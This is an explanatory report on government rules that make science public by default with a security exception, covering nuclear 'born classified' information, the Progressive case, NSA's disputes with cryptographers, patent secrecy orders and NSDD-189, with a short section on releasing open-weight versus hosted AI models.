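# Government science published by default with a security exception: how such rules have worked, and what they imply for AI models

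## What an open default with a security exception is

An open default with a security exception is a rule under which scientists, companies and agencies may publish results or data unless someone with authority gives a security reason to withhold them. Governments apply such rules to the research they pay for, and to satellite images, maps, genetic sequences and weather observations. The security exception, also called a carve-out, specifies who may object to publication and on what grounds.

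US policy on federally funded science is the standard example. Shea (2006), in *Balancing Scientific Publication and National Security Concerns*, a report for Congress, traced the practice to the 1950s. Officials identified in advance the areas of research that might need control, typically weapon systems and nuclear technology, and generally left the rest unrestricted. A presidential directive restated the policy in 1985. Some agencies do more than permit publication. The National Science Foundation, which funds much academic research, expects its grantees to submit significant findings for publication promptly. Shea described a trade-off between the open exchange that science depends on and the risk that it can give useful information to an enemy.

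### The opposite rule: nuclear weapons information

US law makes nuclear weapons information secret by default. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and its 1954 successor created a category called Restricted Data, which covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and on the use of that material to produce energy. Quist's *Security Classification of Information* explains that anything that fits the definition is secret from the moment it exists, without any official act, and is usually called "born classified". Other kinds of information are not secret until an official decides that they should be.

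Congress considered something closer to an open default. The first draft of the 1946 Act would have left basic nuclear science free and restricted only "related technical information". Legislators found it hard to separate the two, and the final Act controlled both. The Act also applies to people who have never worked for the government or seen a government document. Quist pointed out that a private researcher without a security clearance could produce Restricted Data and then have no right to possess it.

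The Energy Department, which now administers the system, has softened it. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), new information within the definition counts as classified only until the director of the department's Office of Classification rules on it, and the director may not classify it if there is significant doubt about the need. Basic science is presumed unclassified. Only the Secretary of Energy or the deputy may classify privately generated information, and must do so in writing. According to Quist, a Secretary first did this in June 2001, for work on separating isotopes with lasers. Writing about an earlier version of the rule, Quist doubted that the Act leaves officials so much discretion. Even in the softened system, information stays secret if officials do nothing, whereas under an open default it would be public.

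The government has gone to court only once to enforce these controls against a private party that refused to comply. In February 1979 *The Progressive*, a magazine in Madison, Wisconsin, sent the Energy Department an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works, and asked officials to check its accuracy. *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), the opinion of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin, records what followed. On March 1 the department's general counsel telephoned the editors and asked them not to publish. The next day another official offered to help rewrite the secret portions. The magazine refused on March 7, the government sued on March 8, and Judge Robert Warren temporarily blocked the article on March 9. He granted a preliminary injunction on March 26. The injunction was a prior restraint, a government ban that takes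 effect before publication, and to Warren's knowledge it was the first of its kind in US history.

The legal theory was also unusual. Goodale (1979), in *'Born Classified'*, a column in the New York Law Journal, noted that the government did not have to show that anyone had classified the information or leaked it. The government only had to show that the article met the statutory definition and that the publisher had the required knowledge. According to *The H-Bomb Case*, the ban lasted six months and nineteen days. The government dropped the suit after essentially the same information appeared elsewhere, so no higher court ruled on the theory. The Restricted Data category remains in use, and legislators are trying to extend it to AI systems. A bill described in KSL's *Can we keep AI from risking national security?* (2026) would count an AI system's generation of such data as an "AI nuclear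 incident".

### The parts of such a rule

Two rules can both make openness the default, with an exception for security, and still work very differently. Much depends on who has to justify the decision, what test applies, who decides and with what expertise, how long they may take, where an author can appeal, when the restriction ends, and what the public learns about it. The table below compares the two US secrecy systems on these points. The general system is based on the Information Security Oversight Office's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which is still in force. The nuclear system is based on the Energy Department's rule and the statute behind it, the U.S. Code's *Control of Information*.

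| Part | General classification | Nuclear weapons information |
|---|---|---|
| Who must justify | The official who wants secrecy, who must be able to identify or describe the damage | Release needs a finding that it is safe, though significant doubt bars a new classification |
| Test | Disclosure "reasonably could be expected to result in damage to the national security" | Publication is possible "without undue risk to the common defense and security" |
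| Who decides | The President, the Vice President, agency heads and officials with delegated authority, who must train in classification every year | One Energy Department director for new information, another for release, and the Secretary or deputy for private work |
| Time limit | 30 days, when a contractor or grantee refers something that may need classifying | 90 days, when staff find no existing guidance that applies |
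| Appeal | An interagency panel, and after it only the President | Within the Energy Department |
| Expiry | Usually 10 years or less, and up to 25 for more sensitive material, with exceptions for human sources and key weapon designs | None, though officials review their guides at least every five years |
| Public reporting | The panel's rulings, and unclassified reports on reviews of agency guidance | A public notice when the department classifies private work |

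The general system covers only information that the government owns, controls, produces or has others produce for it, a limit that comes up in many disputes over science. An official who worries about a private laboratory's paper usually has to use some other power or ask the laboratory to cooperate.

Time limits are hard to enforce. The Information Security Oversight Office's *Reforming the "Court of Last Resort" for Declassification Decisions* (2026) reports that the appeals panel had more than 1,200 cases waiting in August 2026, more than half of them because an agency had missed a deadline. When an agency misses a deadline in that system, the document stays secret and the requester waits in a queue. A deadline protects an author much better if the author may publish once it passes.

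Without public reporting, outsiders cannot judge the other parts. The US government has not published its current framework for reviewing AI models, and Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* that this leaves unclear even which models the framework covers.

### The instruments

Some restrictions bind people whether or not they agree to them. Classification is a formal decision that information is secret, with legal penalties for disclosing it. A secrecy order forbids an inventor to disclose the contents of a patent application. Export control requires a licence to send listed goods, software or technical information abroad, or to share them with some foreign nationals within the country (a "deemed export"). The US rules exempt fundamental research, meaning basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and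 share, but a university can lose the exemption by accepting limits on publication. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control frameworks*, judged that export controls have worked far less well on software and data than on physical goods.

Other instruments are conditions that someone accepts in return for permission, money or data. A licence condition binds a company that needs the government's permission to operate. The main example is the satellite licence, under which the US government can issue a limited-operations directive to stop a company from taking or selling certain images. Grant and contract terms bind researchers who take public money. The most common is prepublication review, in which officials read a paper before release. Shea found that several agencies occasionally wrote it into research contracts, and reported that the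 Massachusetts Institute of Technology had refused contracts that contained it. Controlled access releases data only to approved users who agree to rules on how they use it.

A government can also make an exclusive purchase, buying all of a seller's data on some subject or area so that nobody else can have them.

The last instrument is an informal request, which has no legal force but often works. In March 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. According to Quist, the magazine deleted several sentences and destroyed the printing plates and 3,000 finished copies. In 1979 Bethe gave evidence for the government in its case against *The Progressive*. That case had also begun with a request, made by telephone. Successful requests leave little trace, so any count of formal orders understates how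 much governments withhold.

### A simple test for withholding

The reasoning behind a security exception is a comparison of the harm that secrecy would avert with the benefit it would cost. The inequality below is an illustration of that reasoning, and no agency decides cases by it:

withhold only if p × H × (1 − s) > B

Here p is the chance that publication leads to harm, H is the size of the harm, s is the chance that the adversary would get the equivalent anyway, and B is the benefit lost by withholding. Suppose that p is 0.02, H is 1,000 and B is 5, with H and B in the same units. If s is 0.9, withholding averts 0.02 × 1,000 × (1 − 0.9) = 2 units of harm, which is less than 5, so it is right to publish. If s is 0.5, withholding averts 10 units, so it is right to withhold. The decision changes at s = 0.75, although the paper is equally dangerous in both cases.

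The Energy Department's criteria for new nuclear information are similar but not numerical. The director considers how widely known the information is, whether it would significantly assist an adversary or a terrorist, and what publishing it would add to public discussion, education and economic growth.

Judge Warren's opinion in the *Progressive* case can be read the same way. Warren thought the article might help a medium-sized nation develop a hydrogen bomb faster, though it was not a do-it-yourself guide, since a country would still need a large industrial base and a corps of skilled scientists. The benefit of publishing the technical details seemed small, because the public could debate nuclear policy without them, and the possible harm was thermonuclear war. With H that large, almost any value of p would justify withholding, leaving only s to argue about.

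In June 1979 the magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction, arguing that the secret was out. Two government reports, one of which set out all three key concepts in Morland's article, had been on open shelves in the Los Alamos library for several years, and newspapers and magazines had since printed parts of the story. Warren refused in the U.S. District Court's second opinion in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), because the government had declassified the reports by mistake, which in law did not put them in the public domain, and because the press articles were speculative. Warren admitted being unable to tell whether foreign scientists or agents had obtained the vital data. Estimating s depends on the answer to that question, but a court can decide whether a disclosure was official without answering it.

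The inequality leaves out a good deal, and nobody knows any of its four terms well. In the example with s at 0.9, a tenfold error in p in either direction could put the harm averted anywhere from 0.2 to 20, which is enough to place it below or above the benefit. The terms also depend on one another, because the adversaries most able to use a result are often the ones most able to find it themselves. And s reflects only whether adversaries would get the result anyway, although secrecy often delays them. Warren accepted that other countries might eventually get the hydrogen bomb, but held that the time gained could still be very important.

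Another omission is harm that cannot be undone. Warren used the phrase "disparity of risk" for the difference between a wrongful ban on an article, which a later court can correct, and a nuclear war, which nobody can. Publication is also close to irreversible, while an agency can release a withheld paper next year. This is a fair argument for a short delay in a doubtful case but a poor argument for an indefinite one. An official who applied it to every result that could conceivably lead to catastrophe would end the open default. Withholding can also give information away. The Energy Department forbids people with access to Restricted Data to comment on suspected secrets that appear in the open press, because a comment can confirm that the information is accurate.

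### Open-weight and hosted AI models

Two ways of releasing an AI model also differ mainly in how far the release can be undone. A model of the kind behind today's chatbots consists largely of its weights, the numbers (often many billions) that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model or train it further, including to remove its safeguards. The developer of an open-weight model lets anyone download the file of weights and cannot recall the copies afterwards. The developer of a hosted, or closed, model keeps the file on computers it controls and lets users send requests over the internet, so it can refuse a user, watch for misuse, change the model or switch it off.

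Governments can therefore reverse a decision about a hosted model in a way that they cannot for an open-weight one. *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in July 2026 that two of the company's hosted models were about to return to users with the Commerce Department's permission. An export control could not have removed an open-weight model from the computers of people who had already downloaded it. Yet the pre-release review that the US government was planning that summer would cover only closed models, according to Digital Journal's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026), so it would leave out the releases that cannot be recalled.

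## Cryptography papers and the National Security Agency, 1975 to 1982

Cryptography, the study of codes and ciphers, was an early test of the open default outside nuclear physics. The National Security Agency (NSA), which deciphers foreign communications and protects those of the US government, had almost no outside competition in the field from its creation in 1952 until university researchers began publishing in the mid-1970s. The researchers worked without access to classified material, and the agency had no clear power to stop them. The disputes that followed concerned export rules, secrecy orders and research grants, and ended in a voluntary review.

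### Why public-key cryptography alarmed the agency

In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published "New Directions in Cryptography". Until then, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to share a secret key, for instance by courier. Diffie and Hellman showed how strangers could agree on a key over a tapped line. They also proposed ciphers with two keys, a public one that anyone can use to encrypt a message and a private one that only the recipient holds. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) devised a working cipher of this kind, called RSA. After *Scientific American* described it that August, 7,000 people wrote to MIT for the technical report. According to an internal NSA history quoted in Stanford's magazine (Corrigan-Gibbs, 2014), the agency "regarded" Diffie and Hellman's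 "technique as classified", and "now it was out in the open".

NSA gave two reasons for concern, according to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980). Open research might show foreign governments that their ciphers were weak, or lead them to adopt stronger ones, and the United States would lose intelligence. Researchers might also publish methods that resembled the government's own, which would help others attack US communications. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein 1982), a background paper for the Corson panel on scientific communication, added that cipher equipment stays in use for decades. Some machines in service in 1982 dated from soon after the Second World War, and NSA was designing others to last through 2030. A theoretical advance could shorten the working life of equipment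 already in the field.

Secrecy could also weaken security. Businesses were coming to depend on computers, and Wallerstein noted that foreign agents might cause economic chaos by manipulating business data. Hellman had made a similar argument to Stanford's lawyer in 1977, writing that inadequate commercial cryptography "poses an internal national security threat". Vice Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, who became NSA's director that July, knew of almost no buyers of encryption except governments and drug dealers, so he went to California to find out why academics cared about it. They told him that commercial computer systems would need protection and that the government would not provide it.

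### The Meyer letter

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), the professional society that had published Hellman's papers. Meyer, a member, warned that the society and its authors might be breaking the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the export rules for weapons, which also covered cryptographic devices and technical data about them. On this reading, publishing a paper or giving a talk could count as exporting arms. Meyer gave only a home address, but reporters from *Science* discovered that he worked for NSA. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence later concluded that he had written on his own initiative.

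Hellman's students Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig were due to present papers at an IEEE symposium at Cornell University. Hellman had already asked NSA staff which subjects to avoid, but they had refused to tell him. He then consulted Stanford's counsel, John Schwartz, who concluded that publication was lawful. Neither the executive order on classification nor the Atomic Energy Act seemed to cover unclassified work on ciphers, and a prosecution under the arms export law might fail on First Amendment grounds. Hellman recalled Schwartz warning him that Stanford would defend him in court but could not pay his fine or go to jail for him.

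The IEEE decided to go ahead. Schwartz thought the university could more easily justify defending a professor than a student, so on October 10 Hellman gave the talks while Merkle and Pohlig stood on stage with him. The government took no action.

The Justice Department shared Schwartz's doubts about the export rules. In May 1978 its Office of Legal Counsel advised the President's science adviser that the rules were unconstitutional insofar as they imposed a prior restraint on cryptographic ideas from private scientists. The lawyers thought a requirement for prepublication review might be constitutional if it had precise guidelines and procedural safeguards. The science adviser kept the opinion confidential, and researchers worked under the legal threat of the rules for almost two years before a House subcommittee made the opinion public in 1980. Inman disagreed with the opinion and testified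 that it did not bind NSA.

### The secrecy orders of 1978

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 gave the government a firmer power, though only over people who applied for patents. If the head of a defence agency believed that disclosing an invention "would be detrimental to the national security", the Patent Office had to issue a secrecy order.

On April 21, 1978, George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, received a secrecy order at NSA's request. It covered a cipher device for protecting computers, for which the university's patent foundation had filed a patent application the previous October. Davida could discuss the device only with federal agents, and violating the order was punishable by two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The order gave no reasons, end date or route of appeal. It was also hard to obey, because several students were listening in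 his office when he first heard about it by telephone, and his department might already have sent the technical report to anyone who had asked for a copy. He had to give the government the names of people who had received the report.

The university's chancellor protested, newspapers across the country covered the story, and on June 15 Davida received a notice lifting the order. Inman later called the order a bureaucratic error. Middle managers had requested it although the material was already in the open literature, and NSA had no internal procedure for challenging them.

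At about the same time, NSA obtained a secrecy order on a cheap voice scrambler for telephones and radios that Carl Nicolai and two partners in Seattle planned to sell. NSA's reviewers disagreed about the danger, and Inman personally chose secrecy because he believed doubtful cases should be decided in favour of national security. Nicolai publicly accused NSA of trying to limit Americans' privacy. The Patent Office lifted the order that October, and the partners received their patent in February 1980.

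Publicity got the secrecy orders on both inventions lifted when the legal remedies offered little hope. The House Committee on Government Operations found that, as of 1980, no court had ever reviewed whether a secrecy order was justified. Inventors had filed only 29 compensation claims with the Defense Department since 1945, roughly one for every thousand orders that the department's patent board had requested. The two cases led Inman to require a board of senior NSA employees to agree before the agency sought an order. By 1980 the agency had only seven orders in force, six of them on inventions from the 1930s.

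Inman also said that there would have been no secrecy order if Davida had simply published in a journal. The Act gave NSA no power over a paper whose author never sought a patent, and most of the work that worried the agency was in such papers. An internal panel offered Inman three choices: do nothing, seek new legislation, or try for voluntary compliance. He first sought a law modelled on the Atomic Energy Act, which would have moved cryptography towards the "born classified" rule for nuclear weapons. According to the NSA history that Corrigan-Gibbs quoted, the bill was "dead on arrival" because Congress wanted fewer military restrictions on trade and the Carter administration wanted looser Pentagon control generally.

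### The grant dispute of 1980

The National Science Foundation (NSF) funded some of the leading cryptography research, which gave NSA another chance to influence it. In April 1977 two NSA officials suggested to NSF staff that a presidential directive gave their agency control over all cryptographic work. The staff had checked two years earlier and learned that no such directive covered research. They agreed to let NSA comment on the technical quality of grant proposals but kept the funding decision for themselves. The House committee later found no law, policy or regulation supporting NSA's claims to control the field.

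Reading proposals helped the agency less than it might have hoped. NSA reviewers approved the grant that Rivest then used to develop RSA. According to the agency's internal history, the proposal's wording was so general that the reviewers "did not spot the threat".

In the summer of 1980 Inman wrote to NSF about new proposals from Adleman and Rivest. By Wallerstein's account, NSA had decided that openly publishing the probable results would seriously harm national security. On August 14 an NSF official told Adleman by telephone that the foundation would not fund parts of his proposal, and called the reason an "interagency matter". The next day Inman called Adleman and offered him NSA money instead. Inman told *Science* that the two proposals had looked like good ones to start a new NSA grants programme. Adleman did not want the money. He called the arrangement "a very frightening collusion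 between agencies" and asked what would happen if NSA tried to classify his work and he refused.

NSF itself funded Adleman that December but added a condition. A grantee who produced potentially classifiable results had to notify the foundation immediately, let it review them before publication, and hold them back for up to sixty days while officials decided whether to classify them. If officials missed that deadline, the grantee could publish. If they classified the results, the grantee had to help them secure all related notes and papers.

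MIT, where Rivest worked, objected to the clause because it conflicted with the institute's policy on cryptographic research. MIT also considered the clause unnecessary, since the institute already sent its cryptography papers to NSA whenever it sent them to other specialists for comment. The two sides negotiated different wording, and Rivest received his grant in September 1981.

### The voluntary review

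In 1980 the American Council on Education, an association of universities and colleges, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group with NSF money. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and NSA's general counsel. They first considered a compulsory system, in which authors would have to submit every paper on cryptography, as NSA defined the subject, before publication. They rejected it partly because they could not judge how much secrecy was necessary, since they had neither sought nor received security clearances. They also expected researchers to cooperate more willingly with a request. Their alternative, which they proposed as a trial, worked as follows:

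1. NSA consults the relevant technical societies and decides which research areas the review covers.
2. It invites authors in those areas to send it their manuscripts at the same time as they submit them to a journal.
3. It returns each manuscript promptly, and explains any changes, deletions or delays it wants "to the extent feasible".
4. An author who disagrees can ask for a review by a committee of five, two of them chosen by NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser.
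5. Authors and publishers may decline to take part, and may ignore whatever NSA or the committee recommends.

Davida was the only member of the group to reject the proposal, and he wrote a minority report against any restraints. He objected that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge that applies directly to working cipher systems. The Adleman dispute supports this objection, because Rivest described that project as an inquiry into what makes a computation hard or easy, which is a central question of computer science. Davida also feared that a voluntary system would be a first step towards a compulsory one, and that NSA would cite the group's report as evidence that government controls were necessary. His own experience with a secrecy order had convinced him that universities were unsuited to keeping secrets.

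The House committee reported while the group was still at work, and its misgivings strengthen Davida's case. It observed that the public members had accepted "on faith" that open cryptography posed threats which nobody would name to them. As of September 1980, nobody had given them the Justice Department's opinion on the export rules either, although NSA had known of it for two years. Davida's fear that review would become compulsory was reasonable, given that Inman had recently sought a statute, but review stayed voluntary for as long as it lasted. The line remained difficult to draw, and the scheme dealt with this only by letting NSA draw it after consultation.

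By 1982 authors had submitted about 46 papers. NSA judged that two had national security implications, and it reached an agreement with the authors in both cases. This is a good record, but it leaves out authors who chose not to take part or moved to safer subjects.

NSA was not satisfied. It worried about the precedent and about the risk of running the security review and the journal's review at the same time. Above all, it feared that a "blockbuster" paper reporting a radical breakthrough would get through and do serious damage, and that this would become more likely as more researchers entered the field. Experience with 46 papers cannot settle whether the fear was justified, because such papers are so rare. But a compulsory review might not have caught one in time either, since Hellman thought researchers would "give 100 talks" about a result before submitting it for publication.

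### Why it worked, and how it ended

Wallerstein said the scheme was workable because cryptography had features that other sciences lacked. The field had only a few dozen researchers, most of them working colleagues, who published fewer than 100 papers a year, so NSA could know whom to invite and could read nearly everything. The agency was also competent to judge the papers, since it made and broke codes itself. Few papers caused any problem, which kept the burden on authors small. Wallerstein warned that in other fields the government would find it much harder to judge how a single paper might affect national security.

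An expert agency may still be a poor judge of whether a paper's benefits outweigh its harm to security. NSA was well placed to see how a paper would harm its own operations, but had less reason to consider how banks or telephone users would benefit. *Impacts of Federal Policy Options for Nonmilitary Cryptography* (Walling, Parker and Wood, 1981), a study for the Commerce Department, recommended explicit procedures for weighing those benefits against the harm to security. It recommended that both military and civilian interests be represented in decisions on secrecy orders, and that the government "seldom if ever" apply such orders to cryptography. It also advised against using export rules to restrain scientific talks and papers.

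The review continued for about a decade. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that it eventually "fell apart" because the uses of cryptography had multiplied. Wallerstein's conditions help explain why, since an informal arrangement among a few dozen colleagues is hard to maintain once many more researchers and companies join the field.

NSA also had ways to limit strong encryption that did not involve publication. In the 1970s it pressed IBM to shorten the key of the Data Encryption Standard, a cipher for banks and other civilian users, from 64 bits to 48, and the two settled on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of possible keys, so the cut from 64 to 56 left 1/256 as many keys to try. In 1979 Inman publicly denied that NSA had tampered with the standard to weaken it. Based on documents declassified later, Corrigan-Gibbs judged that denial misleading at best.

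Inman later thought that open publication had done less harm than he had feared. He recalled that strong systems became available but few people outside governments wanted them, so less foreign traffic was encrypted than NSA had projected. This account rests on the recollection of one former director. Even so, his change of position is significant. He had once asked how to slow the spread of encryption, but by 2014 he said he would now want to know how quickly researchers could make it available. He cited the theft of design data for the F-35 fighter as an example of the damage that poor civilian security can do. Hellman came to regret his own conduct, believing that in the heat of the dispute he had listened to his ego instead of working out the right thing to do.

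### Secrecy orders today

The voluntary review has ended, but the Invention Secrecy Act is still in force. The Patent Office screens new applications against a list of sensitive subjects and sends possible matches to the defence agencies. The current list is classified. *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (Nestor, 2026) notes that the 1971 version, the most recent one that is public, included solar photovoltaic generators and inflatable boats.

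USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025), a notice from the Patent Office, describes three types of secrecy order. The first controls technical data, mainly to prevent unlawful export, and allows the inventor to file for patents in certain foreign countries. The second covers classified information, and the third, a general order, covers everything else. An order lasts a year, but the sponsoring agency can have it renewed each year. An inventor can petition to have an order lifted, but the Patent Office forwards the petition to the defence agency for decision. If the petition is denied, the inventor can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. The Patent Office expects only about five such petitions a year, partly because most orders cover inventions by the government or its contractors, who have less reason to object.

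The figures below for 2020 to 2024 are Patent Office counts from *Invention Secrecy Activity*, published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy research group.

| Fiscal year | In force at year end | New | Lifted | New orders on private inventors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 8 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 0 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 6 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 27 | 25 |
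| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 40 | 0 |
| 2025 | 6,543 | 102 | 30 | 18 |

The 2025 figures come from two less authoritative sources. The online article *National Security and the Suppression of Invention* (2024) includes data into 2025, and the video *Your patent sucks* gives the same total. The figures fit the official series exactly (6,471 + 102 − 30 = 6,543). The total is now higher than the 6,149 that the House committee reported for the end of 1958, at the height of the Cold War build-up of secrecy orders.

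Cryptography has little to do with this growth. NSA sponsored two of the 674 new orders in the five years to 2024, and the Navy and the Air Force requested most of the rest.

Nestor argued that the orders on private inventors may be unconstitutional prior restraints, and that inventors have great difficulty getting a court to hear this argument. An inventor may not know why the government chose the application, and may lose standing to sue once the order is lifted. Nestor also considered the Act partly obsolete, because an order can arrive after the information is public, as Davida's did. US patent law lets inventors disclose an invention for a limited time before they apply, and a reform that took effect in 2013 widened this allowance, especially for disclosures abroad.

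## The US rule for funded research since 1982

By 1982 the argument over cryptography papers had spread to American science as a whole. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research Security Policies* (2025) says that senior officials, alarmed by the growth of Soviet military strength, called for tighter controls on journal papers and scientists' face-to-face meetings. Meyer had warned the IEEE that a conference talk could count as an export. In January 1982 Bobby Ray Inman, who had left NSA to become deputy director of the Central Intelligence Agency, told a meeting of scientists that a fair balance between science and national security would be hard to find. Corson, a physicist and former president of Cornell University, later credited that speech with starting a wide debate.

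### The Corson panel

Dale Corson chaired a panel that tried to settle the matter, with sponsorship from the Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and several scientific societies and foundations. Inman, Hellman and Rivest briefed the panel. Its report, the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), accepted that the Soviet Union had acquired a great deal of American technology and gave some exchange visitors intelligence assignments. But the panel found a strong consensus that universities and open scientific communication had supplied very little of what leaked. On campuses, it worried most about the know-how that visitors gain by working in a laboratory for months, which controls on papers would not restrict.

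The panel recommended no restriction of any kind on university research unless the technology met all four of these criteria:

1. It is developing rapidly, and the time from basic science to application is short.
2. It has identifiable direct military uses, or it is dual-use (useful for both civilian and military purposes) and involves production techniques.
3. Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
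4. The United States is the only source, or the other possible sources are friendly countries with equally secure controls.

The fourth criterion is whether a substitute is available, which is the term s in the inequality given earlier. If Soviet engineers could get the same thing from a country with looser controls, the panel would have left the research unrestricted, however useful it was to them.

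Work that met all four criteria might still not deserve classification. The panel called this a "gray area" and expected few cases. Its example was campus research on integrated circuits that merged into manufacturing methods. For such work, the panel would have allowed two limits. A contract could bar nationals of designated countries from taking part in the project, though not from classes or buildings. It could also require authors to send certain manuscripts to the funding agency when they sent them to a publisher. The agency would then have 60 days to ask for changes but no power to order them. The panel wanted the government to record and count every such restriction, and not to apply export rules to gray-area work. It doubted that the voluntary review of cryptography papers would suit other fields.

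### The 1985 directive

President Reagan responded with National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), dated September 21, 1985. The directive, the White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), is about two pages long and cites the panel's finding that universities were a minor source of leaks. Its policy has four parts.

The rule defines fundamental research as work whose results "ordinarily are published and shared broadly within the scientific community", which excludes proprietary research and industrial development, design and production. The definition depends on whether researchers in a field normally publish their results, regardless of how dangerous a result might be, so an alarming finding in such a field is still fundamental research.

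The second part says that the products of such research are to remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible", and that where national security requires control over federally funded work, the government is to use classification. An official who wants to withhold a result must therefore use a formal system with its own standards and record-keeping. The Corson panel noted that most universities will not do classified work, so the government also risks losing the researchers.

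The third part requires each agency to decide whether classification is appropriate before it awards a grant or contract. A university then knows what it is agreeing to and can decline, and a student does not find out after three years that a thesis is secret. Under the National Science Foundation's condition on Adleman's grant in 1980, officials were to decide once the results existed. The drawback of deciding beforehand is that officials must guess what a project will discover, which NSA's reviewers had failed to do with Rivest's grant. The directive partly allows for this by requiring agencies to review existing awards periodically for possible classification.

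The last part of the rule bars agencies from restricting the conduct or reporting of unclassified fundamental research, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes".

These provisions have no equivalent of the panel's gray area. The White House adopted the panel's argument for openness but left out its four criteria, its 60-day review and its count of restrictions.

### The closing words and export control

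Critics noticed the exception within weeks. Lewis Branscomb, IBM's chief scientist, welcomed the directive in a *Physics Today* editorial, *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted* (1985), but warned that agencies had a "more subtle" way around it besides classification. The laws on exporting arms and civilian goods both let agencies control unclassified technical information. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, called the directive's closing words a loophole. It pointed to the accompanying memorandum to Cabinet officers, which stressed that agencies kept their statutory powers over unclassified information and did not mention any need for caution in using them.

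The size of the loophole depended on the export regulations. The Commerce Department's 1986 draft copied the directive's definition of fundamental research and treated university research as normally meeting it, which exempted most university research from control. But the exemption did not cover any project on which the university had accepted specific national security controls. University groups objected that this contradicted the directive, under which only classified research should be restricted.

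The arms export rules contained a similar condition. If a contracting officer adds a clause requiring official approval before publication and the university signs, the project loses its exemption, and foreign students in the laboratory may need export licences to see the data. The directive discourages such clauses but permits the licence requirements that can follow from them.

Congress could also expand the exception directly. The Council on Governmental Relations (COGR), which represents research universities, reported in February 2001 that Congress had moved all satellites, including research satellites and related data, under stricter export controls. NSDD-189 was still in force, but it did not protect research from restrictions imposed by statute.

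### "Sensitive but unclassified"

Contracts were a second way around the rule. In 1987, two years after the directive, the Defense Department issued a contract clause on "disclosure of information", known as the 7000 clause after the last digits of its number. According to Montana State University's *Selected Troublesome/Unacceptable Clauses Related to Information Release and Foreign Nationals*, it was meant for research whose results officials expected to be "sensitive but unclassified". That label covered information that did not qualify as secret but that officials still wanted to protect.

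*Restrictions on Research Awards*, a 2004 report by COGR and the Association of American Universities, reprinted the 7000 clause. It forbids the contractor to release any unclassified information about the contract unless the information is already public or the contracting officer has approved the release in writing. The contractor must request approval at least 45 days before release and put a similar requirement into every subcontract. The clause contains no test for refusing a request and no deadline for answering one, so an official could block a paper by not responding. Under the Corson panel's scheme, an author could publish after 60 days even if the agency objected.

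The attacks of September 11, 2001 made officials more anxious about what terrorists might learn from open science. On November 1, national security adviser Condoleezza Rice replied to a group of policy experts who had written about export controls on fundamental research. In *Condoleezza Rice Letter on NSDD-189* (Rice, 2001), she said that the government would review those controls and that "in the interim" NSDD-189 would "remain in effect". This was a notable commitment to openness so soon after the attacks, but it was provisional and made in a letter to a private citizen.

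It did not stop the restrictions. Duke University had been used to about one government contract a year that required prepublication review of fundamental research, according to Brickley, in *Contract conflicts*, but after the attacks universities were skirmishing with contract officers over new limits. In 2003 the two associations asked 20 universities to report every clause that restricted publication or the participation of foreigners. In about six months they counted 138. The 7000 clause accounted for 47, and AAU and COGR recorded what happened to each:

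| Outcome for the 7000 clause | Cases |
|---|---|
| University accepted it as written | 18 |
| The two sides agreed on different wording | 19 |
| University refused the award | 3 |
| Still under negotiation in March 2004 | 7 |

Two universities accounted for 16 of the 18 acceptances. Most of the others negotiated, often successfully, so the directive had some force as an argument even when an official had ignored it. But each negotiation took time, and a university with less to lose by signing, or less money for lawyers, could easily give way.

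The same universities reported 180 restrictive clauses in the second half of 2007, according to COGR and AAU's *Restrictions on Research Awards* (2008). Limits on publication and on foreign researchers were about as common as before. New kinds of restriction made up nearly all of the increase, and they had spread from contracts to grants. These counts come from organisations that were campaigning against the clauses. They show that the practice continued after the 2001 reaffirmation, but not what share of awards carried a restriction, because the total number of awards is not given.

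### Why officials had to keep restating the rule

The second survey helped prompt a response. On June 26, 2008, John Young, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, told the military services not to restrict the results of unclassified fundamental research. In the memorandum, quoted in FAS's *DoD Renounces Security Restrictions on Unclassified Research*, he also told them not to manage such research in ways that would lead to limits on publication or foreign researchers. Exceptions needed approval from senior leaders. On May 24, 2010, his successor, Ashton Carter, issued a nearly identical memorandum. Carter added that managers should not structure awards so that they became subject to export controls, which directly addressed the problem described above. Aftergood (2010), in *DoD Affirms Policy on Open Research*, found no stated reason for repeating the policy so soon.

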